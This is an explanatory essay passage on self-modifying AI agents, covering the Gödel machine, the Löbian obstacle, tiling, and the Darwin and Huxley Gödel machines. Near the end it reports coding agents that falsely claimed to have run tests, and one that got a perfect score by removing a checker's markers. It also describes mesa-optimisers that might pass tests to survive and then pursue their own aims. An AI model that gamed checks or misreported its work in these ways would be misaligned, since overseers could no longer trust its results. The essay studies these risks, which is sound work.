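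A drawback of evaluating an agent's options by replacing its choice is that the designer must decide which other parts of the world to replace. Suppose the agent and an exact copy play a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing only the agent's choice leaves the copy's choice fixed, so defecting looks better, whereas replacing both makes cooperating look better. Benson-Tilsen prefers to study agents that reason about their actual program because he wants them to recognise such copies for themselves. An agent inside the world can't observe which parts should be replaced, and no experiment can settle what would have happened if it had taken the other act in the same round for the same kind of reason.

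## Changing one's own way of reasoning

The agents in Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem ran the same program throughout, even when it served them badly. An agent that can edit its own program can instead replace the reasoning that keeps leading to the bad choice.

When an agent edits its own program, the effects last longer than those of choosing a single computation. An Othello program that examines the wrong position wastes a fraction of a second and then chooses again, but a change to the rule by which it chooses affects every later choice. If the program has a million decisions left, a change that makes each one better or worse by 0.001 produces a total gain or loss of 1,000.

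The agent must also judge the change using the reasoning it may replace. If it overestimates the value of long searches, it will overvalue any new program that searches for longer. After the change, the new program decides whether to change back.

An agent could justify a change by proving that it will help, or by testing how well it works.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that rewrites its own program only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

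1. **The starting program.** One part is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment and may not be very good. The other part searches for proofs.
2. **The axioms.** These describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the inputs that count as reward, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. They also include the complete starting program. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
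3. **The search.** The searcher runs small programs that write proofs one line at a time. Such a program can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what is in the machine's memory. It therefore can't write an invalid proof. It can also propose a replacement for the machine's program.
4. **The target theorem.** The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the proposed replacement at a certain time $t$ has higher utility than not switching:

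$$u(\text{switch at } t) > u(\text{do not switch at } t).$$

5. **The rewrite.** If the machine finds such a proof before time $t$, it waits until $t$ and hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The designer gives each proof-writing program a probability, usually a higher one for shorter programs, and the searcher divides its time among the programs accordingly. In phase $i$, it runs each program for at most $2^i P$ steps, where $P$ is that program's probability. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets up to 128 steps in phase 10 and 256 in phase 11, so if it needs 200 steps to find a proof, it succeeds by phase 11.

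When the machine reads its own memory, it changes parts of that memory, such as the counter that tracks which instruction comes next. The machine therefore checks whether a piece of memory will stay the same during the reading before it records the contents as a theorem.

### How the machine counts the cost of searching

Utility in the target theorem is usually the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. If the machine does not switch, its present program keeps running and searching for other replacements. The comparison therefore includes both the time further search would take and the better program it might find.

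Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 per hour. It has found a replacement program that would earn 1.5 per hour but stop searching, so switching now is worth 1,500. If another 100 hours of search would lead to a program that earns 1.6 per hour, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 1.6 = 1,540, and the target theorem is false. If the search would take another 300 hours, waiting is worth 300 + 700 × 1.6 = 1,420, and the machine should switch now.

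This accounts for the resources that thinking uses more completely than most approaches do, but only in the theorems that the machine proves. The machine starts searching by following its initial schedule, without first deliberating about whether to search, and this stops the regress. If it never finds a proof, the time it spent searching is lost. Schmidhuber argues that no further levels are necessary, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must already take account of the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites.

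Small rewrites may be easier to justify than large ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and work out the details later.

### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a much better program may exist that the searcher would never find. Bounded optimality is more demanding, since it compares a program with every other program the machine could run.

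The result also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the machine has an axiom that its memory never fails, it may prove that it should delete its backups, and then lose everything at the first fault. Schmidhuber suggests using axioms about probabilities, since all real hardware makes errors, but those probabilities could also be wrong.

The machine also ignores any improvement that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Some proofs should be easy. If the starting problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase, and the machine could earn reward just by pressing a lever, a short proof may show that it should skip the set-up. The machine may also be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile without calculating the exact gain. But Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions,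 the machine can never prove a target theorem.

Schmidhuber says this shouldn't worry us, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This seems too quick, because people often adopt better methods after seeing good results, without any proof. He could answer that the machine can use such results too, by proving from them that a change is useful in expectation. The machine would then need axioms that connect past results with future ones, and a proof about how a complicated program will behave in a world the machine only partly knows.

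### Why a prover can't approve its equal

Löb's theorem makes one important kind of proof especially hard to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" refers to a property that repeats from each version of an agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Before building the successor, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

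1. The parent reads the successor's program and proves that the successor will do X only if T proves that X is safe.
2. The parent still needs to prove "if T proves that X is safe, then X is safe". It can't foresee what the successor will do, so it needs this for every act open to the successor, including flooding the workshop.
3. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that flooding the workshop is safe, then it is safe" only if T also proves that flooding the workshop is safe.
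4. The parent can therefore approve the successor only if T proves that every act open to the successor is safe. Flooding the workshop isn't safe, so T would have to prove something false.

A parent whose formal system proves only truths therefore can't approve this successor, even though the successor would do nothing unsafe. The parent could allow only acts it has already proved safe, but then the successor couldn't use any plan the parent hadn't thought of.

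The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. That successor can approve only a still weaker one. For example, the first agent might use a basic system and ten extra axioms, each stating that the system made up of the earlier axioms is reliable. Each generation gives up one axiom, so the eleventh has none left and can't approve a successor of this kind.

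An agent that only wants to go on thinking faces the same problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent's future self is just another part of its world, so relying on its own future proofs is much like relying on a successor's proofs.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine when a replacement program would keep searching for proofs from the same axioms. To prove that the replacement's later rewrites will be useful, the machine seems to need to prove that those axioms can be trusted. Some rewrites may avoid this, because the target theorem only compares two programs. If the replacement will make the same choices as the present program but sooner, the machine may not need to prove that those choices are good.

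In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard proposes a way to avoid the obstacle. Löb's theorem applies only to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, which deals with infinitely many numbers. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits of information. Hibbard argues that agents could therefore restrict their reasoning to finite sets, using a theory in which a program could answer every question by checking all the cases.

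This removes the logical problem but doesn't help the parent much, because the parent could never check so many cases. It wanted a faster successor because it couldn't work out the consequences itself. Hibbard himself thinks an agent's inaccurate models and limited memory and speed are more serious problems than the logical ones.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They named the problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can predict exactly what a much smarter mind will do. People handle a modest version of this problem. Someone about to visit a new city may plan her route but trust her future self to choose each step.

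In the standard theory, an agent cannot trust its future self to choose well without also knowing what it will choose, because the theory assumes that the agent is logically omniscient.

An agent that simply assumes its later reasoning is sound runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button eventually, but the day doesn't matter. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have good reason to believe that a later version will. It trusts tomorrow's version, concludes that some later version will press the button, and does nothing. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. If the reward fell by 1% for each day of delay, the agent would have a reason to press the button today, so the paradox depends partly on the agent not caring about delay.

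According to *Embedded Agency*, a good theory has to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and this paradox, but by 2019 the results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that seek a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, assuming that outcomes depend only on an agent's outward behaviour. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires itself to turn left tomorrow does as well as one that pretends to rewire itself and then turns left. It follows immediately that an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance gains nothing by rewiring itself, because every policy that involves rewiring has an equally good one that doesn't. But this agent makes all its choices at once, so it never has to trust a later choice.

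The more interesting result covers an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only that its later self will take whichever act it then estimates to be best. Suppose a robot values the coast road at 60 and the hill road at 55. Tonight it can wire itself to take the coast road tomorrow, or it can leave its wiring alone and decide tomorrow.

- If it values "whichever road I choose tomorrow" at 60 or more, it has no reason to rewire itself.
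- If it expects to choose badly and values tomorrow's choice at 57, it would rather rewire itself tonight.

Demski and colleagues assume that the robot is in the first position. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, like assuming that a chess player knows how good her next move will be before she knows what it is. They also assume that each rewiring fixes only one later response, and that the robot can make its choices one at a time without missing any need to coordinate them.

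*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, allows for errors in how the robot values its later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that such an error carries over to the result without growing. If the robot undervalues tomorrow's choice by at most 3, it never values rewiring itself more than 3 above staying as it is. The robot comes to trust itself fully only if the error shrinks to zero as it learns, for every rewiring it might consider.

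These theorems show when an agent has no reason to tamper with itself, but not how it could find improvements. They assume that only outward behaviour matters and treat a rewiring as a fixed response, so they leave out changes that would let the agent think faster or more accurately.

Logical inductors instead avoid the obstacle by trusting their later credences without requiring proof that those credences are right. But this trust holds only in the limit, and only for later stages of the same algorithm, so it doesn't settle whether an inductor should trust a different algorithm.

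Demski and colleagues would like to combine logical induction with choosing policies. One difficulty is that an agent would need credences about what it will believe later, and a sentence listing all of an inductor's credences on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has a credence in that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that combining it with some further conditions would lead to a better theorem, but they haven't proved this.

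### Judging changes by their results

Testing a new program doesn't require a proof or a full understanding of it. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built programs that changed themselves and occasionally undid any change that had not led to faster reward. He considers this method much weaker in theory, because it only measures how useful past changes have been. It also can't undo a change that destroys the program.

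Hibbard proposes an agent that learns from such records. An agent can't calculate what it would conclude with a faster computer without having that computer. But it can learn how its results have improved as its resources grew. For example, a chess program's rating rises fairly predictably with the depth of its search, so its designers can estimate how strong an improved version will be before they build it.

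Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply testing to agents that write software. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to edit code. The system begins with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent examines some of its failures and edits its own code.
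3. The system tests the new version on programming problems.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The agents changed their tools and working habits but not the language model. Some learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, or to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

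| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |

These scores are less reliable than they look. The SWE-bench problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a selection that OpenAI audited in February 2026. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The starting agent and the best agent used the same language model, so memorised answers alone can't explain the improvement, though better tools may have made those answers easier to use.

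The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept its evaluation fixed, since agents couldn't edit the benchmark or the rule for picking parents. A separate experiment illustrates why this matters. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't, and the researchers scored them on how rarely a checker caught this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checker relied on.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that the agents with the best scores do not always have the best descendants. Their system therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants do. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score from 40% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two systems' results differ by only two problems, so the finding about descendants is more important than the score. In *Hyperagents* (2026),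 Zhang and colleagues also let agents edit the procedure they use to improve themselves, but the researchers still chose the tests.

### What tests can't show about later decisions

Suppose a new program passes all 300 of its tests. If the tests are a random sample of the decisions it will face, it probably fails less than 1% of the time. But over a million decisions, even a 0.1% failure rate means about a thousand failures, and one may ruin the agent. A program that changes itself will also face decisions unlike those in the tests, partly because of its own changes.

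*Embedded Agency* gives a simple example of how little testing can establish. A program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. An observer can watch the output but can't read the code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. To be certain that a program of a given length will never print a 0, the observer would have to watch for longer than the longest such delay among programs of that length. This delay grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate.

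Few real programs resemble this worst case. Using short or fast programs does not remove the problem, because a slightly longer program can wait enormously longer. A single proof could cover every later output, but only if its axioms were true of the machine and its world. Tests can reveal a false axiom only in the situations that someone tries.

Permanent changes are even harder to test. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can never fully learn the effects of such a change, because at any point it will have seen only some of them.

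### Procedures with aims of their own

A system that tries many ways of thinking and keeps those that score well is running a search. *Embedded Agency* argues that if such a search is powerful enough and covers a wide enough range of programs, some of the programs it finds may themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. The paper calls these mesa-optimisers.

A mesa-optimiser's objective must lead to good scores in the tests, or the search would have rejected it. But it is likely to be simpler than the objective of the original search, because a program that had to repeat the whole search would be no help. A search for programs that make good pizza might find one that aims to knead dough. That program may score well in every test but do worse later, when kneading more dough no longer makes better pizza. Evolution, the usual real example, favoured organisms that reproduce, but people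 want many other things, and some use contraception.

A sufficiently capable program might also realise that it is being selected. It could then do well in the tests just to survive, and pursue its own aim once they were over. More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose it if it could tell them from real use.

One objection is that a search may be unlikely to find such mesa-optimisers, even if the space of programs contains them. *Embedded Agency* does not estimate how likely this is. It also concedes that "optimisation" and "search" are ambiguous, and that one can regard evolution as optimising many things or nothing. A program that scores well may have only useful habits, like the language models that learned to write shorter chains of thought.

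Another objection is that designers can restrict the search to ways of building stairs, and exclude programs that have stairs as a goal. *Embedded Agency* replies that powerful programs that act as agents may do better on hard problems, so a search for good results will tend to favour them. This seems plausible for a very wide search, but less so for one that makes small changes to code that people can read.

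The agent that removed the checker's markers is only weak evidence for the argument. It didn't need an aim of its own, because the score directly rewarded what it did. The researchers could also read its code to see how it had cheated. The language model's reasoning would have been harder to read, because it is spread across billions of numbers, but their system didn't change the model.
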